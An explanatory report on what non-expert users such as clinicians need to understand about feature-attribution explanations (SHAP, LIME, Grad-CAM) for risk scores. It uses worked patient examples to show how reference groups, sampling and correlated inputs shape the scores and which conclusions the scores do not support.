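# What non-expert users need to understand about feature-attribution explanations in high-stakes decisions

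## What feature-attribution explanations are and who relies on them

Feature-attribution explanations show how much each input to a predictive model contributed to one of its predictions. They accompany scores from models that are too complicated to read directly. A typical one appears in a hospital patient's electronic record, as a bar chart below the patient's estimated 45% risk of deteriorating within a day. Bars pointing right show inputs that raised the estimate, and bars pointing left show inputs that lowered it. A fast breathing rate has a long bar pointing right, a high potassium reading has a shorter one, and a normal blood pressure has a bar pointing left.

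The 45% comes from a predictive model, a program that uses facts about a case to estimate something nobody knows yet. Developers build it by fitting it to past cases with recorded outcomes. Some models are short enough to write on a card. Many others combine dozens of inputs through hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and even their developers cannot tell by inspecting the model why this patient got 45% and another got 20%. An attribution is a score computed for each input after the model has made its estimate, and it offers an explanation of that estimate.

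That screen is invented, but doctors can order something similar. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software feeds up to 22 measurements, such as temperature, white cell count and age, into a large set of decision trees. The doctor gets back a risk, one of four risk categories, and the clinical and laboratory data that weighed most heavily in the result. Several of the paper's authors work for Prenosis, the company that makes the test. Among 6,027 patients at seven US hospitals, 8% of those in the lowest category had sepsis within a day, against 84% in the highest. A doctor who treated every patient in the highest category as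 septic would therefore be wrong about roughly one in six, and could not tell which ones from the risk number alone.

### Local and global explanations

The bar chart for one patient is a local explanation, which covers a single case. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases. People easily confuse the two because both often appear as a ranked list of the same inputs.

*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives both global and local explanations for a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients. Over the whole group, the input with the largest average score was the ratio of two blood proteins, CRP (which rises with inflammation) and albumin. Its average was 0.32, compared with 0.15 for qSOFA, a quick bedside severity score. For one patient, whose predicted risk of death was 84%, the same ratio contributed +0.31. The global and local scores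 are similar here, but they can differ. The global score averages the size of the individual scores and ignores their sign, so it cannot show whether the ratio raised or lowered a particular patient's predicted risk. A patient with a low ratio might have a negative score or one close to zero.

Most users see attributions as either bar charts of factors or heat maps. Bar charts are used for models that work from tables of data, such as blood results, income or previous contacts with a welfare agency. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are used for images. For example, the software might lay a red patch on a chest X-ray over the part of the lung that counted most towards a finding of pneumonia.

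Three methods produce most of the displays in this literature, and the next section covers the computation.

- SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction for a reference group among the inputs, using a sharing rule from game theory.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's answers to them, and fits a simple linear model to those answers.
- Grad-CAM, a method for image models, finds the areas of the picture that most affected the score for a given label and colours them in.

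*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a November 2026 paper on bedside monitoring, says that developers have largely settled on SHAP for models of patient deterioration.

### The readers

Most people who see these displays at work don't know how to make them. They include doctors and nurses, case workers who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, loan staff who have to justify a refusal, and sometimes the patient or applicant the prediction is about. "Non-expert" here means only that they have no training in machine learning. An intensive-care specialist knows far more about potassium than the person who wrote the software, but may not know what the display's potassium bar is measured against, because medical training doesn't cover that.

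Even among doctors, training in AI is limited. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, found that 27% had received no AI training from any source. Of those who had received some, 11% described it as "a lot", or about 8% of all respondents. These figures cover AI training of any kind, which may not have included feature attributions.

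The AMA gave no current figure for how many doctors use AI to predict risk. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) puts overall AI use in the AMA's survey at 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% named at least one use. The most common were summarising research and writing notes, neither of which involves a risk score. The closest figure is the 17% who used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024, though this may include chatbots as well as scoring models.

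Hospitals report much higher numbers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks and 55% used it to help read medical images. But doctors can ignore a model their hospital has installed, as seems to have happened in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, a trial in kidney transplant care. When the researchers asked the physicians how often they had used the risk score, one answered 100% and nobody else went above 30%. In another small sample, the 57 acute-care clinicians who answered the survey in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 22 had ever used AI in practice. Regular use by individual doctors therefore looks much rarer than access to these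 models, which is now common in American hospitals.

### What the explanation is for

Developers tend to justify explanations by saying they build trust. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* argues that clinicians must understand a model's reasoning before they can trust its predictions, because they answer for treatment mistakes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* adds that physicians are less likely to rely on predictions that nobody can adequately explain. These arguments are about getting doctors to accept the model and don't help a patient whose prediction is wrong.

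For that patient, the explanation has to help someone notice the error. Go back to the screen with the 45% risk. Suppose the nurse knows that the laboratory flagged the potassium sample as damaged, which can push the reading up falsely. The bar chart reveals that the estimate leans on that reading. The nurse can now discount the 45% and repeat the test, which the bare number would never have prompted. This is the best case for feature attribution, and it depends on three links:

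1. *The scores describe the model correctly.* If potassium has a long bar, the potassium reading really did push the estimate up by about that much.
2. *The reader understands the scores.* The nurse takes the bar as a fact about the model's estimate, and does not conclude from it that potassium is making the patient ill.
3. *The reader acts better because of the scores.* The nurse repeats the test, and over many patients such changes do more good than harm.

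Researchers can test each link separately. They can test the first, a property called faithfulness, without human readers by altering an input and checking whether the prediction changes as expected from that input's score. The second requires a test of whether readers understand the explanation. To test the third, researchers have people decide cases with and without the explanation, and these must include some cases where the model is wrong.

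Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A reader can misunderstand a faithful chart, or understand it but be too busy to act on it. If the chart is unfaithful, a reader can understand it and still be misinformed.

Readers can easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to them. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* treats the match between the top-ranked inputs and established markers of sepsis as a strength of the model. The match gives some reassurance about the model, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful, because a chart full of familiar risk factors would look right to a doctor whether or not it matched the computation. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* (Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers models for predicting heart damage from cancer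 drugs, warns that a plausible explanation can give false reassurance about a wrong output.

The second link has a trap of its own, which is that researchers can measure understanding in two ways. Self-reported understanding is what readers say they understand, usually as a rating: "I understood why the system gave this score", from 1 to 7. Objective understanding is what they get right on questions that have a correct answer, such as which input lowered the estimate most. A reader can rate the chart 6 out of 7 and misread it, and the rating will not reveal the mistake. The regulator asked for the more demanding kind of evidence in the case of the sepsis test. In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2024) named over-reliance and incorrect interpretation of results as risks to health, and required an assessment showing that the intended users can interpret the results correctly. (A later section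 takes up what the law expects of explanations in general.)

### Reliance, and why more trust is not more safety

The third link requires a way to score what people do. The usual method classifies each case by whether the model was right and whether the user followed it.

| | User follows the model | User overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
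| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance, in the paper's sense, requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Filling in the table is less simple than it looks. If a doctor already suspects sepsis and the model then flags sepsis, their agreement reveals nothing about whether the doctor relied on the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance only over cases of disagreement:

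γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ ]

Here *y*ᴬᴵ is the model's recommendation, *y*ᴴ is the human one, and *a* is the final choice. γ is the probability that the decision-maker goes with the model when the two recommendations differ. A study that counts only final agreement with the model will mix reliance with cases where the human had already made the same recommendation.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same idea to a single user who decides first, sees the advice, and decides again. It defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to the model's wrong one. This is narrower than the cell in the table, because it excludes a doctor who starts out wrong, sees the model make the same mistake, and doesn't change the answer, even though that doctor has also followed bad advice. Two experiments that both report "over-reliance" can therefore be counting different people.

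A deeper objection to the table is that it grades reliance by how each case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this a problem because the user could not have known the outcome and luck plays a part. The paper instead calls reliance appropriate when the user defers to the model in cases where the model can be expected to do better than the user. The objection is strong for risk scores. If a patient with a 45% risk of deteriorating does not deteriorate, the model was not wrong in any useful sense, because it predicted that more than half of such patients would be fine. The table fits yes-or-no outputs better, such as an alert that fires or a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm or rule out. Still, experimenters can count outcomes, and the table's four cells remain the most practical vocabulary for the evidence in later sections.

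They also show what is wrong with treating trust as the goal. A user who trusts the model more will follow it more often, which moves cases from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Under-reliance falls, but over-reliance rises unless the user has also become better at spotting errors.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that as people follow the model in a larger share of cases, their joint accuracy approaches that of the model alone. If a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a nurse who always follows it gets 80 right, while one who overrides it 20 times could get anywhere from 60 to 100 right, depending on which cases are overridden.

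Now suppose 15 of the nurse's 20 overrides correct errors and 5 make correct answers wrong, so 90 of the 100 decisions are right. Then the hospital adds a persuasive bar chart to the screen. The nurse's trust goes up and the overrides drop to 4, of which 3 correct errors and 1 makes a correct answer wrong. Now 82 decisions are right. The chart would look like a success on a trust questionnaire, but 8 more patients in every 100 would get the wrong decision.

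The same chart could help a different nurse. One whose 20 overrides caught 5 errors and spoiled 15 correct answers would get 70 right, and would do better by always following the model. So whether a rise in trust is good or bad depends on how well people were overriding the model before. Attieh and colleagues cite a systematic review of explanations and clinicians' trust that is consistent with this. Most of the studies it covered found that explanations raised trust, but the review concluded that trust is not beneficial in itself, because too much trust in wrong advice can harm accuracy, as can distrust of correct advice.

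## How the scores are computed, with a worked patient example

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM measure how a model's output changes when something about the case is altered. They differ in what they alter and how they convert the changes in output into scores. SHAP needs the longest explanation because each score is based on a comparison with other cases, and someone reading a bar chart of the scores may never learn which ones.

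### SHAP, step by step

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the gap between the model's prediction and the reference average as the winnings.

This example uses a model simpler than any hospital would use, with only two inputs: blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The patient has low blood pressure and high lactate, and the model estimates a 45% risk of deterioration. SHAP then computes the scores in four steps.

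1. *Choose a reference group.* Here it is everyone admitted to the hospital. The model's average prediction for them is 10%.
2. *Find the average output when only some inputs are known.* Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the blank with other people's values. To treat only blood pressure as known, it gives every reference patient this patient's blood pressure, leaves their lactate alone, and averages the predictions. The result is 20%. With only lactate known it is 25%, and with both known it is the patient's own 45%.
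3. *Add the inputs in every order,* and note how far each one moves the output when it joins.
4. *Average each input's movements.*

| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Lactate first | 45 − 25 = 20 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| **Average** | **15** | **20** |

Blood pressure gets 15 percentage points and lactate gets 20, which together make up the 35-point gap between 10% and 45%. Alone, blood pressure adds 10 points and lactate adds 15. The order matters because the remaining 10 points appear only when both readings are present. Averaging over the orders splits those 10 points equally.

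The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

- φᵢ is the score of input *i*, and *d* is the number of inputs.
- *S* is a set of inputs already known before *i* joins. It can be empty. The sign Σ means adding up over every such set that leaves out *i*.
- *v*(*S*) is the average output when the inputs in *S* are known, and *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) is the average once *i* is known as well. The difference is what *i* adds.
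- |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 6 (0! counts as 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

For blood pressure, *S* is either empty or contains lactate, and each fraction is ½, so the score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15. With a third input there would be six orderings. Blood pressure would come first in two of them and last in two, so those two cases would have a weight of ⅓ each. It would come second in the other two, once after each of the other inputs, so those two cases would have a weight of ⅙ each.

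Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring rule meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when its effect grows. Developers sometimes cite this as a reason to prefer SHAP. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen *v*, including the reference group and how to fill the blanks.

Filling in values this way combines this patient's blood pressure with lactate readings from people whose blood pressure was quite different. A developer can avoid such mixtures by averaging only over reference patients whose known readings match this patient's, but matching can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a toy model that recommends job applicants to a moving company and looks only at whether the applicant is male.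 For a man who is a good lifter, matching gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because every good lifter in the invented data is a man. Without matching, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets zero.

Researchers disagree about whether matching or mixing is better. Some object that matching confuses association with cause, and others that mixing tests the model on combinations of values that never occur, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics by Sarpong and Commey (2026). The common version of SHAP uses mixing, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026). A bar chart looks the same with either method, so users can't tell from the chart which one was used.

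### The same patient against a different reference group

The next calculation uses the same patient and model, but the reference group is patients in intensive care instead of all admissions. The average prediction is 40% with nothing known about the patient, 38% with blood pressure known, 50% with lactate known and 45% with both.

| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 38 − 40 = −2 | 45 − 38 = +7 |
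| Lactate first | 45 − 50 = −5 | 50 − 40 = +10 |
| **Average** | **−3.5** | **+8.5** |

The blood pressure bar now points left, which makes low pressure look protective, although the model treats low pressure exactly as it did before. Many patients in intensive care have pressures that the model rates as more dangerous, so substituting this patient's pressure for theirs lowers the average predicted risk. Among all admissions, the same reading is unusually low, so substituting it raises the average. The scores are also smaller because they now add up to a gap of only 5 points.

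Both charts are correct. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats SHAP scores as explaining why the model gave this prediction rather than the average one. One chart explains why the patient's risk is higher than that of the average admission, and the other explains why it is slightly higher than the average in intensive care. A nurse who doesn't know which comparison the software made cannot tell what a left-pointing bar means.

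Signs can flip with real data too. Merrick and Taly used a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and examined a well-educated person with a surprisingly low prediction. Compared with everyone in the data, education scored −0.01. They then sorted the comparison cases into five clusters according to the scores each case produced. Education scored +0.08 against a cluster holding 28% of the cases and −0.47 against one holding 2%, so the near-zero score had averaged out larger effects in opposite directions. Because the clusters were based on the scores themselves, groups picked for other reasons would usually differ less.

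A developer can also choose the comparison group to suit the reader's question. In a loan example, Merrick and Taly explained why an applicant had a predicted default risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while credit score, income and debt relative to income all scored 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applicants, recent accounts scored 0.11 and the other three rose to between 0.02 and 0.03. A refused applicant presumably wants to know how they differ from the people who were accepted, and the first set of scores would have shown their income as irrelevant.

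Clinical papers have no common practice for choosing what to compare a patient with. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares each patient with an average healthy one. The tutorial *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes SHAP as measuring deviation from the population average, and cautions that the "average" patient may not resemble typical clinical cases. For example, if 90% of admissions have a risk of 2% and the rest have a risk of 82%, the average is 10%, which is no patient's actual risk. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data rarely have a neutral value to use instead, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the scores fundamentally.

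The choice of reference group matters less when the candidate groups are alike. *RelShap* (2026) argues that drawing reference cases from the training data or from the full data set makes a negligible difference, provided the two have similar distributions. This should reassure a developer choosing between two samples of the same hospital's admissions, but it doesn't help with a choice between admissions and intensive care, where the patients differ by design.

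Displays often omit the reference group. Sarpong and Commey write that users "rarely see" the mathematical choices behind attributions, though this is their impression of the field, not a count of displays. A reader of *HepDecide*, a prototype for assessing liver disease, could assume the wrong comparison. For each patient, the prototype lists the five biomarkers with the largest SHAP scores and flags each as above, within or below its normal range. A doctor who sees "below normal" next to a score may well assume that the score is also measured from normal, but for the prototype's tree models, the reference is a distribution built into the trees.

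Two more choices in *HepDecide* would be hard to spot from the screen. The scores explain the model's raw estimate, before calibration adjusts predicted risks to better match observed rates, so they may not add up to a calibrated percentage. Across its three models, the five highest-ranked inputs made up only 58–73% of the total average score size, so adding up five bars would leave out part of the gap. Günther and colleagues want the supplier of an explanation to take responsibility for such details by stating in plain language what the user can and cannot conclude.

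### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates LIME with a prediction that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count in favour of the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME computes the scores in five steps.

1. *Split the case into parts that the software can switch off.* In a text these are words, and in a picture they are patches of similar pixels. For a table of patient data, the software usually cuts each measurement into ranges, and a part is "on" when a copy's value falls in the same range as the patient's.
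2. *Make altered copies,* each with a random selection of parts switched off. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies when they timed the method.
3. *Run the complex model on every copy.*
4. *Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.* The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width that the developer sets.
5. *Fit a line.* The software looks for a starting value plus one number per part that best reproduces the model's outputs, with close copies counting most. Those numbers are the scores. With many parts, it first narrows them down to a handful.

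The width σ can change the scores a good deal, even for the same model and patient. Suppose that in the first example, with averages of 10, 20, 25 and 45, LIME makes equal numbers of the four kinds of copy, fills in replaced readings from all admissions, and takes *D*² to be the number of readings replaced. With σ = 1, a copy with one replaced reading counts 37% as much as the original, and a copy with two counts 14%. The fitted line then gives blood pressure about 17 points and lactate about 22. With σ = 0.5, distant copies hardly count, and the scores rise to about 20 and 25. With a very large σ, they fall to 15 and 20.

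The user does not see the settings the developer chose, which include the width, the number of copies, the number of factors to show and, for patient data, where one range ends and the next begins. Two nearly equal blood pressures can produce different copies if they fall in different ranges. The developer can also fix the random seed, the number that determines which copies the software makes, as *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction* did with LIME on patient data. Fixing the seed gives the same chart every time, but another seed might have given a different chart.

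Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a straight line may fit badly if the model's output curves sharply even for cases very similar to the patient's. They suggested measuring how well the line fits and showing the user the result.

### Sampling shortcuts in SHAP and the variation they add

Exact SHAP scores require the model's average output for every possible combination of known inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, while the 22 measurements the Sepsis ImmunoScore can use would have about 4.2 million, each requiring an average over the reference group. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. For models made of decision trees, however, a method called TreeSHAP can use the structure of the trees to calculate exact scores quickly. For other models, the software has to estimate the scores.

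One way is to try a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. Another is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived by replacing LIME's closeness weights with weights that make the fitted line produce Shapley values. In the first example, the line must pass through 10% when neither reading is known and 45% when both are, and the two cases where only one is known get equal weight. The scores are again 15 and 20. With many inputs, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the combinations.

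Developers also save time by using a sample of the reference group, often 100 cases. Merrick and Taly show how rough the resulting scores can be, using a prediction that customers would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 reference cases, the time of day scored −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first estimate had the wrong sign, and an ordinary bar chart would have shown it without warning.

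Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much the choice of reference cases changes the ranking of factors. They kept the trained model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different sample of 100 reference cases. In one large credit data set, with a neural network, the top factor differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, about diabetes and German credit, the same type of network kept the same factor on top in about 96–97% of runs. So a user can't assume that the top factor is stable, though in some settings it mostly is. Lower ranks are less stable. In one German credit example, a rerun replaced all three leading reasons for refusing a loan.

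Better sampling helped only partly, reducing disagreement about the top factor from 42.9% to 32.0% in the large credit data set. Condensing the reference cases into clusters made reruns agree much more closely, but on the same data it produced scores roughly three to eight times further from those calculated with the full training data than random sampling did. A chart can therefore stay nearly the same across reruns because the software has replaced the reference group with a simplified one.

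Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread of the scores. In their credit test, one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. A clinic with a similar model could run SHAP five times for one patient, but repeating the calculation for every patient every few minutes might be impractical.

### Grad-CAM

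Heat maps need a different method, because a single pixel means little on its own. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes one for convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Later layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which still records where in the image each pattern appeared.

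1. *Run the image through the network* and keep the output of that last layer. It consists of many small grids, called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position.
2. *Choose a label,* such as pneumonia, and calculate the gradient of its score for every cell of every grid. The gradient is how fast the score would rise if that cell became slightly more active.
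3. *Average the gradients over each grid.* This gives one weight per pattern, positive if the pattern favours the label and negative if it counts against it.
4. *Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together,* cell by cell.
5. *Set negative totals to zero,* enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it in.

In symbols, the map is max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ), where *A*ₖ is the grid for pattern *k* and αₖ is its weight. Suppose there are two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their strengths are 2 and 3 gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the software colours it. A cell with strengths of 1 and 4 gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which becomes zero, so it stays blank, just like a cell where neither pattern appears. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to find the regions that support a label. A doctor therefore can't tell from the map whether a blank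 area of lung counted against pneumonia or didn't count at all.

The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer's grid was 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 30 centimetres wide, each cell would be about 2 centimetres wide. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges between cells, so the coloured patch can appear to follow the anatomy even though the calculation had no such detail.

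Grad-CAM has no reference group and, unlike SHAP scores, its colours don't add up to the prediction. The developer's hidden choices include the network layer, the label and the colour scale. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating one label from another. The map also depends on the label, so the same X-ray has a different map for pneumonia than for fluid around the lung. If red always marks the highest value in an image, every image will have a red spot, however weak the evidence for the label.

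## Which conclusions the scores support and which they do not

A SHAP score supports only a narrow statement. In the worked example, the model put a patient's risk at 45%, 35 points above its average for all admissions, and the method assigned 20 of those points to lactate. A doctor usually has other questions, such as what to treat and whether to believe the 45%. Five answers that a reader might take from the chart do not follow from the scores.

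### "Change this input and the risk will fall"

Suppose a model predicts higher risk when potassium is either low or high. A normal reading is roughly 3.5 to 5, and one patient's is 2.9. The model gives this patient a risk of 18%. If only the potassium reading changed, the model would give 10% at 4.0 and 30% at 6.5. When the software substitutes other people's potassium readings, the average risk is 12%. If we assume for simplicity that a given potassium reading adds the same amount to the risk whatever the other readings are, potassium's score is 18 − 12 = +6 points, and its bar points right.

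Lowering this patient's potassium would raise the model's estimate, although a reader could take that bar to mean that potassium is too high and ought to come down. Raising potassium to 4.0 lowers the estimate to 10%, but if the estimate then climbs in a straight line, it is back at 18% by 5.0 and reaches 30% at 6.5. A similar patient whose reading is already 6.5 would get a score of +18, also pointing right, but would need potassium lowered. The sign comes from comparing the patient's current reading with other people's readings, and it does not show whether raising or lowering potassium would reduce the estimate. The size of the bar also differs from the size of the benefit, since a correction to 4.0 would lower the estimate by 8 points, not 6.

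*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes the same point with the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the score for x is +2. An output of 2 is the highest the model can produce, so any change to x would lower it, even though the positive score and above-average x might suggest that a higher x would be better.

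Such errors can be common even in simple models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied a family of one-input formulas whose shape depends on a random number. Under their assumptions, the score's sign did not match the slope's direction in at least a quarter of cases.

### "This factor causes the disease"

Suppose the doctor does know the shape of the potassium curve and prescribes potassium tablets. The reading rises to 4.0 and the model's estimate drops to 10%, but the patient may be no safer. If most of the low readings in the training data came from people taking water tablets for heart failure, the model may have learned to use low potassium as a sign of heart failure, which the potassium tablets do not treat.

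Sarpong and Commey say that published applied papers have made three causal claims: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The potassium example contradicts the second claim. Sarpong and Commey do not name or count the papers, so their list is evidence that researchers make these mistakes, but not of how often.

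The last statement can be wrong even when the model is accurate and the scores describe it correctly. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the paper's invented data, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. People who ate a lot of carbohydrate get negative scores for it, as if a large breakfast protected them from diabetes.

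A healthy person who had eaten nothing would have a glucose reading of about 85, so a reading of 125 suggests diabetes. After 100 units of carbohydrate, though, a healthy person would be expected to have a reading of 125. The model therefore correctly lowers its estimate when it has the breakfast information, and the negative score correctly describes what the model did. A reader who takes breakfast to be a cause is mistaken, because in these data it has no effect on whether anyone has diabetes.

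Martin and Haufe correct the score by adding a diagram of what causes what, and carbohydrate then gets no credit. Someone must supply that diagram, because data alone generally cannot reveal it. For a model with 22 clinical measurements, this would mean working out how all 22 affect one another and the disease.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend a more limited causal reading. They treat the numbers entered into the model as causes and the model's output as the effect. Changing one of those numbers is then an experiment on the software, which doesn't require knowing how potassium affects the body. They require SHAP to fill the blanks by mixing. Matching breaks the causal reading because it can give a score to an input the model ignores, as it did with lifting ability in the moving-company example.

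"The potassium reading raised the model's estimate" can be a sound causal claim if it means a comparison with the reference group. "Potassium raised the patient's risk" needs separate medical evidence. The first statement on Sarpong and Commey's list is defensible as a claim about the software, although a reader who sees "caused" may well take it as a claim about the patient's body.

### "This factor matters for all patients"

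A patient with a potassium of 4.0 and the same other readings would get a score of −2, compared with +6 at 2.9 and +18 at 6.5. A chart for one of these patients does not show the scores for the other two.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues examined how much a user can learn from one person's explanation about the model's predictions for others. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that was still possible once the user knew the first person's prediction. SHAP does not meet even this weak standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. For any finite list of other patients, every set of predictions that was possible before the user saw the first patient's scores remains possible afterward, because some tree gives those predictions and still reproduces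 the scores exactly. A deep enough tree can put each of the other patients on a tiny branch of their own without changing the parts of the model that determine the first patient's scores.

Looking at charts for several patients doesn't remove the problem, because the negative results extend to any finite number of explanations. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited. A tree with at most three levels of splits has at most eight different outputs, so it cannot give every patient a separate branch.

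Developers do limit depth in practice, but they often add many trees together. A sum of 100 trees with six levels each can amount to a single tree with 600 levels and up to 2⁶⁰⁰ outputs, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The guarantee still holds in theory, but it is of little use to a doctor with only a few charts. Anyone who wants to know what matters across patients needs a global explanation or, better, the model's outputs for many patients.

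### "A low score means the factor is irrelevant"

Creatinine and urea are two blood tests that tend to rise together when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model adds 12 points to a patient's risk because of poor kidney function and draws on the two tests equally, so each gets a score of 6. Age gets 8 and ranks first, although kidney function added more to the risk. If the developer had left urea out, creatinine might have received all 12 points and ranked above age. Another model could rely entirely on creatinine and give urea a score of zero, even though urea carries much the same information.

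Correlated inputs can also change the scores of the other inputs on the chart. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives how the scores change when a model receives an exact copy of one of its inputs and SHAP fills the blanks by matching. If matching had produced the averages in the first worked example, listing the same lactate result twice in the record would change the scores but leave the predictions the same.

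| Input | Lactate listed once | Lactate listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 15 | 16.7 |
| Lactate | 20 | 9.2 |
| Lactate (copy) | – | 9.2 |

Changing the number of columns moved blood pressure from second place to first, although nothing about the patient changed. Even together, the two lactate scores come to only 18.3.

A relevant input can score zero for other reasons too. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that in some models, an input relevant to the prediction has an exact Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. Opposite effects can also cancel out, as they did for education in the income example.

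This mistake can also affect decisions that involve many patients. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values to judge which entry criteria were necessary. The study concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's survival result. Those criteria may have had no effect, but the scores alone could not establish that.

One remedy is to score correlated inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. A chart with a single bar for kidney function would avoid splitting the score between creatinine and urea, though someone would still have to decide which tests belong together.

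### "The factors look sensible, so the prediction is right"

The chart for the nurse with the damaged potassium sample was sensible, since high potassium is a familiar danger sign and the model did use it. The estimate was still unreliable because the potassium reading was wrong. A model that has learned the usual risk factors will list them whether its prediction is right or wrong. Many patients in the Sepsis ImmunoScore's highest category turned out not to have sepsis, and presumably many of them had the abnormal readings that doctors associate with it.

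A score that seems wrong also doesn't show that the model should ignore the feature. In Martin and Haufe's data, breakfast information improves the prediction, even though a chart on which a large breakfast counts against diabetes looks absurd.

Scores that highlight sensible factors aren't necessarily faithful either. Researchers often test heat maps by checking whether the brightest area falls inside a box that an expert drew around the abnormality. Sarpong and Commey object that this test confuses plausibility with faithfulness. A map could match the box perfectly while the model relied on something outside it, such as a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

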